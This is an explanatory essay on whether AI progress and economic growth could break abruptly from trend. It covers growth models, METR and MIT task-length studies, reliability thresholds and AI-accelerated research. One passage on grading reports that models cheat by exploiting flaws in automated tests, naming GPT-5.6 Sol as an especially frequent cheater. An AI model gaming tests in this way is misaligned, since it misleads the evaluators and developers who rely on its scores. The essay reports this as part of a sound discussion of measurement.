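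If machines do all the work, they can build more machines without waiting for workers. In the values that Jones and Tonetti use, machines are worth 2.5 years of output, firms invest 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. New investment then adds 8% to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 5%, so the stock and output both grow by 3%, an ordinary rate. If machines were twice as productive, growth would be 11%, and if they were four times as productive, it would be 27%. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the research on AI that can do essentially all work, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

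### Better ideas

The research loop has a similar condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises the amount of improvement made each year by more than 1%, progress speeds up without extra researchers or chips. If it raises that amount by exactly 1%, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If it raises it by less, that rate falls over time.

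Algorithmic efficiency affects later research in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises yearly improvement by 0.4% through the effect of past discoveries. The same rise makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises yearly improvement by 0.8%, which adds another 0.4%. The total is 0.8%, less than the 1% rise in efficiency, so progress slows. If AI were twice as useful to researchers, the total would be 1.2%, and progress would speed up.

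In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first effect alone is well below the threshold, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers. For the same reason, fully automated research need not cause an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would certainly cause one, but each improvement may be so much harder to find than the last that progress doesn't accelerate. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that if AI does only part of the research, the speed-up depends on how many of the tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

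Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops would sustain acceleration by itself once AI does the research:

- about 50% for better software
- about 65% for better chip technology
- about 80% for producing more chips

These are judgements, not measurements. The loop most likely to work is also probably the slowest, because somebody has to build the chip factories.

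The loops can also reinforce one another. Better AI brings in money that pays for the chips and data used to make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues note that a single AI company's revenue can drive this loop before AI has much effect on GDP.

### Models in which bottlenecks slow the acceleration

In a 2019 chapter on AI and growth, Aghion, Jones and Jones took the pace of automation as given and modeled its effect on output. If each year machines take over a constant percentage of the tasks people still do, growth settles at a constant rate, so automation can continue for a century without growth accelerating. Their model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

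In Jones and Tonetti's model, when machines' share of income is steady, output per person grows at a constant rate of approximately *x*/(1 − σ) plus the rate at which people themselves improve, which the paper puts at 0.5% a year. Here *x* is the percentage by which the tasks left to people shrink each year, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

| Yearly fall in the tasks left to people | Growth with elasticity 0.3 | Growth with elasticity 0.6 |
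|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| 4% | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| 8% | 11.9% | 20.5% |
| 20% | 29.1% | 50.5% |

The first row uses their starting rate for US business. Actual growth per person has been nearer 2%, partly because other influences on productivity have been slightly negative. AI can speed up growth only by making *x* rise. In the last section's example, AI automated one percentage point of tasks each year. Growth sped up because that point was 2% of the remaining tasks when half were automated, but 10% when 90% were automated.

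Jones and Tonetti let research determine *x*. In their main case, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If output rises by 1% and research spending rises with it, the stock of ideas eventually rises by only a third of 1%, because ideas get harder to find. This makes machines 1.4% more productive and people 0.2% more productive. Once firms have reinvested, output has risen by about another 0.95%.

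Each round is thus slightly smaller than the last, and growth doesn't explode. With the population growing by 1% a year, growth rises toward a constant 19%, but extremely slowly. It reaches 2.5% in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than on the old trend. Before full automation, growth on this path accelerates smoothly and too slowly for anyone to notice from one decade to the next.

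Jones and Tonetti also consider two ways the process could end. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, but if people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth falls back to 0.5%, the rate at which people improve. The two paths look the same for about 75 years, so no one could use growth figures from those years to work out which ending was coming.

In their other case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Each 1% of extra output then leads to about another 2%, and growth explodes. It passes 6% a year by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives a slightly faster version that reaches 13% in 2040. Both versions start with growth above 4%, about twice the actual rate, so they describe an economy in which the faster improvement has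 already begun.

Even this explosion would come with plenty of warning. Jones and Tonetti check it with a single equation in which growth rises with output. In that equation, the first four-year doubling of output ends about 3.7 years before output becomes infinite, and the first one-year doubling starts about 1.9 years before, so the path passes Christiano's test. It would fail only if each 1% of extra output led to more than another 3%.

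Both cases depend heavily on ChatGPT's dates for past automation. If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower limit on machines' advantage over people in US business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before most firms had used generative AI.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the past rate of automation is a poor guide to systems that can learn almost any task. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker at general labour by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that the elasticity would stop mattering once human labour was no longer the weak link. This is partly right, because slow human improvement would no longer hold output back. However, Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the next limits, and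 the elasticity would still determine how severely scarce energy held output back. The forecast also depends on robots that don't exist yet, whereas Jones and Tonetti draw on seventy years of data.

### Why growth takes off so early in GATE

GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, produces much faster growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth of 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI to be able to do roughly 50–70% of them. Potlogea and Ho had expected the bottlenecks to matter more.

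GATE includes bottlenecks, but they are weaker than Jones and Tonetti's. Its default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, compared with their 0.3. By the formula above, 20% growth then requires the tasks left to people to shrink by about 8% a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, the same pace of automation would produce about 12% growth. With GATE's elasticity but the historical pace of 1.7% a year, growth would be only about 5%. So the speed of automation explains more of the result than the weaker bottlenecks do.

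That speed comes from investment. AI workers multiply far more quickly than people because companies can make more chips, improve each chip and find algorithms that need less computing. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and much of that could go to AI after full automation, so the best plan in the GATE model is to spend $25 trillion on AI in 2025 alone. Potlogea and Ho compare this with Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which was promised $500 billion, a fiftieth as much.

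Potlogea and Ho suggest two reasons why actual investment in AI is so far below what GATE projects. AI developers might capture only part of the value they create, and investors might doubt that full automation is possible. Adding both considerations to the model cuts the first year's investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the world may be investing too little, but they acknowledge that investors may know something the model leaves out. The model's early surge in growth depends on investment that hasn't happened, and they consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

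A better test of the result is a version with these two obstacles in which people also can't move to other tasks. In this version, growth is 12%, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century, when AI can do 40% of tasks. It becomes explosive only around full automation. Before then, growth accelerates without a sudden jump in both versions, but with the obstacles more of the acceleration comes towards the end.

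Sceptics object that GATE ignores the time firms need to adopt AI, the robots needed for manual work, and the power of large companies to restrict supply. Some AI researchers think it is too cautious, because it leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI and can't represent an explosion in software that leaves the rest of the economy behind. These criticisms don't cancel out, because slow adoption and a lack of robots would affect growth before AGI, while a software explosion might not affect output until later.

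GATE's early growth also can't continue unless AI keeps taking over tasks or something else improves. At this elasticity, the last section's formula implies that AI that did 30% of tasks for free would raise output to about 2.4 times its original level, equivalent to just under five years of growth at 20%.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

Growth can also explode when neither research nor reinvestment would be enough alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. For growth to explode, these feedback loops together have to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose each 1% of progress leads to another 0.6% through software research and another 0.5% through the money it brings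 in for chips and experiments. Either loop alone would fade, but together they add 1.1%, so growth speeds up.

In their simulation, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so something outside the model would stop this first. Bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. In the earlier formula, scarce human work limits output at any moment, but the limit rises as people's share of tasks shrinks, and it rises faster and faster if *x* keeps growing. Growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's fast case for the same reason. The two models therefore differ more in how soon automation could outpace bottlenecks than in whether bottlenecks matter.

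This is the clearest case of AI short of AGI causing an explosion, because people would still do 95% of the work outside software research. But the combination may be unrealistic. Choosing research questions, judging uncertain results and managing long projects are useful skills in many other jobs, so an AI that could do all software research might soon be able to do much more than 5% of everything else. Growth accelerates continuously once software research no longer needs people. Whether output breaks from its trend at that point depends on how abruptly AI takes over the last research tasks, which the simulation can't show because it starts after AI has taken them over.

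Tom Davidson's central estimate in his 2023 report on takeoff speeds was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, as investment grew and AI increasingly sped up its own development.

For an upper bound on how much three years could change output, suppose firms used AI immediately, the share of tasks it could do rose evenly, and production needed only cognitive tasks. In the last section's strict case, output would grow by 50% in the first year and double in the second. When that first one-year doubling began, output would be only 1.88 times its level without AI, so it couldn't already have doubled over four years, and the path would fail Christiano's test. Steady progress in capability can therefore produce a fast takeoff if it takes only three years.

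### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI will probably help with some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues find that this is likely to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows down. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing, 90 for one part of the process and ten for another. AI finds ways to halve the computing needed for the first part every year, but can't improve the second. The total falls to 55 units after a year, so efficiency rises by 82%. It rises by 53% in the third year and 22% in the fifth. Efficiency can never rise more than tenfold unless somebody also improves the second part.

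A spurt can also end because the work AI is good at has a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, optimization can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where researchers can check results cheaply, such as making a finished model run faster. Designing a new kind of model is harder to check because a test may require an expensive training run. Several spurts could follow one another as AI learned to improve different parts of AI development, so a sudden acceleration would be weak evidence that AI progress had become self-sustaining.

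Their rough calculation suggests that it hasn't yet. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, though the figure seems to be rising.

Even if AI research began to accelerate itself, growth in the rest of the economy might not speed up. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" abilities that are enough to improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that raise output. AI could become superhuman at optimising code but remain mediocre at work it had little data on, so GDP could stay near its trend while AI research accelerated rapidly. This supports the first half of Yudkowsky's forecast without his assumptions about regulation. For the break in growth to follow, the narrow abilities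 would have to lead to broad ones, perhaps because much better algorithms could learn other work from less data.

Another source of broad ability is the data that firms generate when they use AI. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a loop in which automated work produces data that make further automation worthwhile. If the data from a group of industries are mostly useful within that group, it can automate quickly while people still do most of the work elsewhere.

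Without investment in more machines, this loop eventually becomes very slow. The tasks left to people might halve in ten years, again in the next twenty, and a third time in the forty after that. In the strict case output would double over each period, so growth would fall from about 7% a year to 3.5% and then to less than 2%. But when firms can reinvest, extra machines produce more data as well as more goods, and the data never wear out. Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth then explodes in finite time, even if tasks are hard to substitute for one another and extra data soon become much less useful. Their proof doesn't establish how long this would take.

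## Do AI capabilities rise broadly or in jumps?

Most of the growth models in the last section assume that AI takes over tasks at a smooth pace. But an AI system might fail at a whole class of work until one release and then do it well, and output could then jump even if people do all the tasks AI can't. Two research groups have measured how AI's success changes with the length of a task. Researchers at MIT found that models improve a little at nearly everything at once. METR's results look more like large gains on short tasks first and then on long ones.

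### Six thousand job tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, on tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of work tasks by occupation. It included only tasks on which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, about 63% of the catalogue. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic examples of each task that contained all the necessary information, and the models answered in at most 700 words. People with experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without knowing a machine had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

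The results cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Raters found 60% of the answers usable without changes and 50% at least as good as an average worker's, including 27% that were better. Task length made little difference. If models succeed on 60% of two-hour tasks, they succeed on about 53% of twenty-hour tasks, a drop of 6.6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in length. In half of the 22 occupational groups, length had no statistically detectable effect, though some of these groups had few ratings.

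The best models improved at a similar pace on short and long tasks. Their success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that continues, models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88–97% of the time by 2030, and better than an average worker 78–91% of the time. Mertens and colleagues call these projections an upper bound, because computing power and algorithms may not keep improving as quickly. The upper bound now looks doubtful, since the newest model in their study dates from August 2025 and progress at one leading company has apparently sped up since then.

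### Flat curves and steep curves

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To find it, METR times people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 26 minutes, so its success rate falls quickly as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues fitted their formula to METR's data and found a slope four times as steep as in their own data.

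Both groups fit a formula in which the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. The table applies the two slopes to a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of one hour and to a successor with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Time the task takes a person | Flat curve, old model | Flat curve, new model | Steep curve, old model | Steep curve, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
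| 6 minutes | 57% | 63% | 75% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 57% | 50% | 75% |
| 10 hours | 43% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 37% | 43% | 10% | 25% |

If the horizon becomes ten times longer, the success rate rises by six or seven percentage points for tasks of every length on the flat curve, whereas on the steep curve it doubles for ten-hour tasks.

The two groups roughly agree on how fast the horizon is growing. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it doubles every 2.7 months. After METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. At either rate, the horizon grows tenfold in nine or ten months. But at the MIT study's slope, the success rate on a typical task would take about twelve years to rise from 10% to 90%. It would take a little over three years at the slope of METR's pooled data, and less than two at the slope of GPT-5's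 curve alone. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates because, on a nearly flat curve, a tiny improvement can multiply the horizon.

In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak worked out what horizons might mean for automation. Suppose the number of tasks longer than a given length halves each time that length doubles, and AI can do every task shorter than its horizon but none longer. Each doubling of the horizon then halves the work left to people. If the horizon doubles every six months, AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to 97% of them in two years. Barak calls this extremely aggressive, partly because it ignores adoption. It also assumes that AI's success rate falls from 100% to zero at the horizon, which the MIT results contradict for the work they cover.

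Even the gradual pace is fast by the standards of growth models. In the MIT data, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, or falls by 22–27% a year. Jones and Tonetti start from a 1.7% yearly fall in the tasks left to people, and in their formula a fall of 20% a year gives growth of about 29%. But firms don't hand over work as soon as a model can do it, and the MIT tasks leave out most physical work. If AI eventually did for free every task that passed the study's first screen, and all tasks in the catalogue counted equally, output in the strict case would rise to 2.7 times its original level and stop there.

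A smooth average can also hide jumps on individual tasks. If the success rate rises by ten points in a year, models may have become slightly better at every task, or they may have gone from failing to succeeding on a tenth of tasks. METR's results show a good deal of the second pattern. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two patterns have much the same effect on total output as long as the jumps on different tasks come in different years, but they have very different effects on someone whose job is one of those tasks.

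### What explains the difference

Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap between the METR and MIT slopes. METR includes very short tasks that models almost never fail, but removing them barely changes the slope. Errors in estimating how long tasks take would flatten the MIT curve, but typical estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think the most likely cause is that the tasks differ in kind. Finding a bug often takes a long chain of dependent steps, so one mistake ruins the result, whereas a memo can be longer without needing a longer chain.

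The field of work can't fully explain the difference, because computing and mathematical tasks in the MIT study have almost the same flat slope as the rest. These tasks took people about 20 hours on average, but the models answered each in a few hundred words and couldn't open a file or run a program, whereas METR's agents have to produce something that works. The MIT study's slope may be flat partly because the study turned long jobs into short questions, which removed many of the steps where an agent could go wrong.

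Data from real work support this. OpenAI tracks how often its agents complete research tasks for its own staff. Between March and autumn 2026, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%, according to the news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At the MIT study's pace, 23% would have risen to only about 27% over the same months. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the rise may reflect changes in what staff chose to delegate.

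Agents' success rates also fall steeply as tasks get longer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), estimates from OpenAI's data that its agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Making tasks roughly ten times longer therefore lowers their success rate from 80% to less than 50%. At the MIT slope, it would fall only to 75%. For work that an agent carries out over many steps, METR's picture seems more accurate.

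Grading differs too, because METR mostly uses tests that a computer can run, and these can be too generous. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) found that agents' code often passed its tests but very rarely passed a person's review. Models can also cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same setup, and its estimated horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated those attempts (METR, 2026).

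Errors by human raters could also flatten the curve. If raters sometimes accept bad work and reject good work, high success rates look lower and low ones look higher. But rating errors alone would turn METR's slope into the MIT slope only if raters were wrong more than a third of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Rating errors and errors in task length together could explain more of the gap.

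Barak expects a "messiness tax" when models move from tidy tests to real work, and suspects that it divides the horizon by a constant. If so, horizons on real work would grow at the same rate as on tests, but reach each level later. Naam finds that at 80% success, horizons predicted from benchmarks are about 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in practice. If horizons double every three months, a constant gap of that size means a delay of about 15 months. But Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would mean that horizons on real work also grow more slowly.

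Both research groups leave out physical work, and neither tests how well a model works with other people over weeks or learns how a particular workplace operates. METR gives its tasks to people who know nothing about the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes two hours for a new freelancer, not for the employee who would normally do it. If learning on the job is the missing ability, as Patel argues, neither study would show a sudden improvement in it.

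METR's latest results cover some work that computers can't grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that abilities that computers can check are still growing exponentially, while judgement lags behind. METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that models designed for them useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Meanwhile, AI has proved major mathematical conjectures. Progress is therefore uneven across kinds of work, and neither a broad rise nor a single jump describes it well.

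### Pass marks and "emergent" abilities

In 2022 several groups of researchers argued that large language models gain some abilities abruptly. On certain tests, models scored almost nothing until they reached some size, and then scores rose sharply. Researchers called these abilities "emergent", and the jumps seemed to mean that nobody could predict the next model's abilities by studying the current model. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps might come from how people scored the tests.

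Take a test of sums whose answers have ten digits, and suppose that a model gets each digit right independently.

| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement in AI models can look like a jump when only whole answers are scored. On problems with long numerical answers, a model that gets 70% of digits right will get almost no whole answers right, while one that gets 99% of digits right will get most of them. The improvement is real, but scoring whole answers makes most of it appear only as per-digit accuracy nears 100%.

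Whether such a jump is an illusion depends on how the answer will be used. A company can't pay its staff using a sum with one wrong digit, so counting only fully correct answers reflects the value of the work, and the jump is economically real. When people fill the gaps in AI's work, partly correct answers can be useful too. If a bookkeeper is going to check the figures anyway, getting nine digits out of ten right may already save time.

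The pass mark in the MIT ratings was 7, and scores of 4 to 6 meant that an answer was useful but needed edits. At least nine in ten answers scored 4 or more. The number of answers that need no editing will rise sharply as models improve from 6 to 7, but workers who edit drafts will already have had most of the benefit.

### When nobody has to check

The most important pass mark is the one that determines whether the process can run without people, like the auditors' error limit in the bookkeeping example.

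Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and AI can do it for almost nothing. Checking the AI's result takes a person 15 minutes, and the checker catches every mistake and redoes the failed tasks by hand. A mistake that nobody catches takes the equivalent of 25 hours to fix.

| AI's success rate | Average time with checking | Average cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39 minutes | 10 hours |
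| 90% | 21 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 98% | 16 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 15.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 99.9% | 15.1 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

When AI succeeds 60% of the time, it already saves a third of the person's time. After that the gains get smaller, because checking never takes less than 15 minutes. At a success rate of about 99%, skipping the check starts to save time on average, even counting the time lost to errors. The time saved doesn't jump at that point, because both options take equally long, but from then on every tenfold fall in the error rate cuts the expected time lost tenfold. The last 15 minutes of the original hour are therefore saved only once AI is too reliable for tests built around a 50% success rate to detect further improvement.

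How sudden this is again depends on the slope. If the fitted curves held at such high success rates, going from 99% to 99.9% would take six or seven years at the MIT study's pace and one or two at METR's. Mertens and colleagues warn that their formula is least certain at the extremes. The threshold also depends on how much time an uncaught mistake wastes. If it wastes 2.5 hours instead of 25, checking stops being worthwhile at a success rate of 83%, so firms would stop checking AI-written internal notes years before they stopped checking AI-prepared tax returns.

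METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even when a model succeeds on every run of a task, a firm can't conclude that the model is reliable enough to use. METR runs each task six times, and a model that fails one time in ten has about an even chance of succeeding in all six.

Gains at 50% success don't always bring gains in reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, twice GPT-5's. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, almost the same as GPT-5's. Then in early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at 80%. METR had revised its tasks in between and its margins of error are wide, so these figures may exaggerate the jump, but it is still the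 closest thing in these data to a sudden gain in reliability.

A high score on a single try can also hide poor reliability. Suppose a model is always right on 90% of the questions in some job, and right 70% of the time on each of the others. An employer who asked every question once would see a score of about 97% and probably conclude that the model needed no supervision, even though it is unreliable on one question in ten.

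Barak suggests another possible threshold. People sleep, change jobs and share work with colleagues, so they divide even enormous projects into pieces that take a day, a week or a few months. An AI that can do any such piece might also be able to combine them to complete projects of any length. Its horizon would then become unlimited soon after it reached some ordinary span of human work.

This requires reliability as well as the ability to do long tasks. An AI that completes each week-long piece 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of completing twenty in a row. The chance is much better if it can recognise its failures and try again. Otherwise, a person has to inspect every piece, and the project takes at least as long as the inspections. Barak's threshold could therefore produce a real break before AGI, but only once AI can check long pieces of work. METR's latest results suggest that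 AI's ability to judge work is improving more slowly than its ability to do it.

### Has the trend itself broken?

Even without a jump, AI's abilities could start to improve faster, as METR's time horizons already have. *METR Time Horizons* reports that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. According to the post, the faster growth comes from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and will probably slow once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

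The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model a score, chosen to fit the results across all the benchmarks. This makes it possible to score models that have taken only some of the tests, and to compare old models that fail current tests with new ones that get full marks on earlier tests. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, but this is hardly a break in the trend.

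A single score hides some unevenness across skills. Lee (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the model 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the usual rate. Lewis (2026) argues more fundamentally in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of extra ability. Benchmarks only rank models, so stretching one part of the scale can make steady progress look like an acceleration, or the reverse. Success rates at particular jobs avoid some of this problem because firms can convert them into hours and money.

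The best evidence of a recent acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks examining unreleased models and internal records. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with research. They were confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it.

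Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models were included, the figure was 1.4. Naam argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI is improving fastest on those tasks.

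This could have been a one-off step up, perhaps from training a larger model, or part of a continuing acceleration, which the research loop in the last section would produce. Continuing acceleration would make the past pace of progress a poor guide to the years ahead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after. He argues that with the unreleased models included, the points no longer fit a single step and look like continuing acceleration.

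Even so, a doubled pace isn't a discontinuity in Grace's sense, because no single advance produced many years' worth of ordinary progress at once. If success rates on the MIT tasks also began to rise twice as fast, a typical task would still take about six years to go from 10% to 90%. Ranking higher on the index also hasn't yet made models acceptable employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its staff.

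## Has AI short of AGI made new activities possible?

People can fill gaps in AI's abilities only with abilities they have themselves. This smooths progress in activities where people lack one ability, but leaves a threshold where they lack several. For example, if people have only four of the ten abilities an activity needs, the activity is impossible until AI supplies the other six.

To see how many years apart such thresholds could be, suppose AI has a 10% chance each year of gaining any given ability that people lack, regardless of which others it has gained.

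| Years from now | Activities open, one ability missing at the start | Activities open, six missing at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 65% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 46% |
| 30 | 96% | 77% |

Each activity that requires six abilities AI lacks still becomes possible on a single day, but those days are spread over several decades, with very few at the start. The exception would be a group of activities that all depend on the same missing ability. Patel thinks much office work, for example, depends on AI that can learn on the job.

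AI's record so far gives some idea of which pattern it is following. For each success, it matters whether people could already do the activity, how much of it they still do, and whether anyone produces more as a result.

### Proteins and medicines

A big enough improvement in one step of existing work can amount to a new activity. Before AlphaFold, biologists usually found a protein's shape by growing crystals of it and firing X-rays at them, which could take years for a difficult protein. They had worked out about 200,000 structures in half a century. By 2022 DeepMind had published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million, which would have taken 50,000 years at the old average pace. Biologists can now survey nearly every protein in an organism, which nobody could have done in a laboratory.

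People still do most of the work that comes before and after predicting a protein's structure. AlphaFold learned from structures that people had found by experiment, and a drug company can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking the protein will help a patient. AlphaFold can raise output only through the research that uses it, and medical research takes a long time to lead to something people can buy.

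Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is further along. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Drug companies already did both jobs without AI, so AI made existing work faster. Insilico took about a year and a half to get from the protein to a candidate drug, instead of the more usual three or four years. But the Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally want before they approve a drug, began only in September 2026, more than five years after the company had chosen its molecule. Laboratory safety tests and smaller trials in people came first. Patients can't yet buy the drug, so its effect on output is still to come.

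As with vaccines, most of the wait for a new drug would remain even if AI sped up its design. AI could do more by choosing drugs that work. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI reduced that to eight in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, although none would arrive sooner. Rentosertib is only one drug, so it can't show whether AI lowers the failure rate.

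### Driving and software

Driverless taxis do a job that people already do well, so the activity isn't new, but they are a good example of a threshold because they save labour only once nobody has to stay alert at the wheel. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Rare situations caused much of the delay. In his 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky recalled that the last 0.1% of driving conditions had unpleasantly surprised people who thought machine learning would suit the job. Regulators added to the delay. California requires one permit to run cars without drivers and another to charge passengers, and in 2023 it suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

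Crossing the threshold to driverless service produced no jump in economic output. Waymo had to buy cars, build depots and start again in each new city, and people still clean, charge and repair the cars and give them remote guidance when the software can't handle a situation. In spring 2025 it provided about 250,000 paid rides a week. At $20 each, that is $260 million a year, or roughly a hundred-thousandth of US output. A fleet a hundred times as large would still account for about a thousandth, and many of its passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a driver.

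Software needs no permits or depots. AI agents can now write large programs, including the operating system that Google's agents built. Programmers could have written those programs too, but AI lets more people create software. A shopkeeper who can't program and couldn't afford a programmer can now get a small tool for tracking stock. AI supplied the one ability the shopkeeper lacked, even though millions of other people have it. Many such activities will probably become possible one by one, and each is small.

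Counting lines of AI-written code exaggerates what the code adds. The largest example is a mathematical proof of about 17 million lines, which Anthropic's Claude helped to write in November 2026. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, five days after the proof's release, Claude and a group at Anthropic posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length.

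### The proofs of 2026

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released code that proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. This proof is the strongest case of AI helping to do something that people had failed to do. The field had changed quickly. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that only six months earlier, OpenAI had announced the first solution by a language model to a fairly famous open problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

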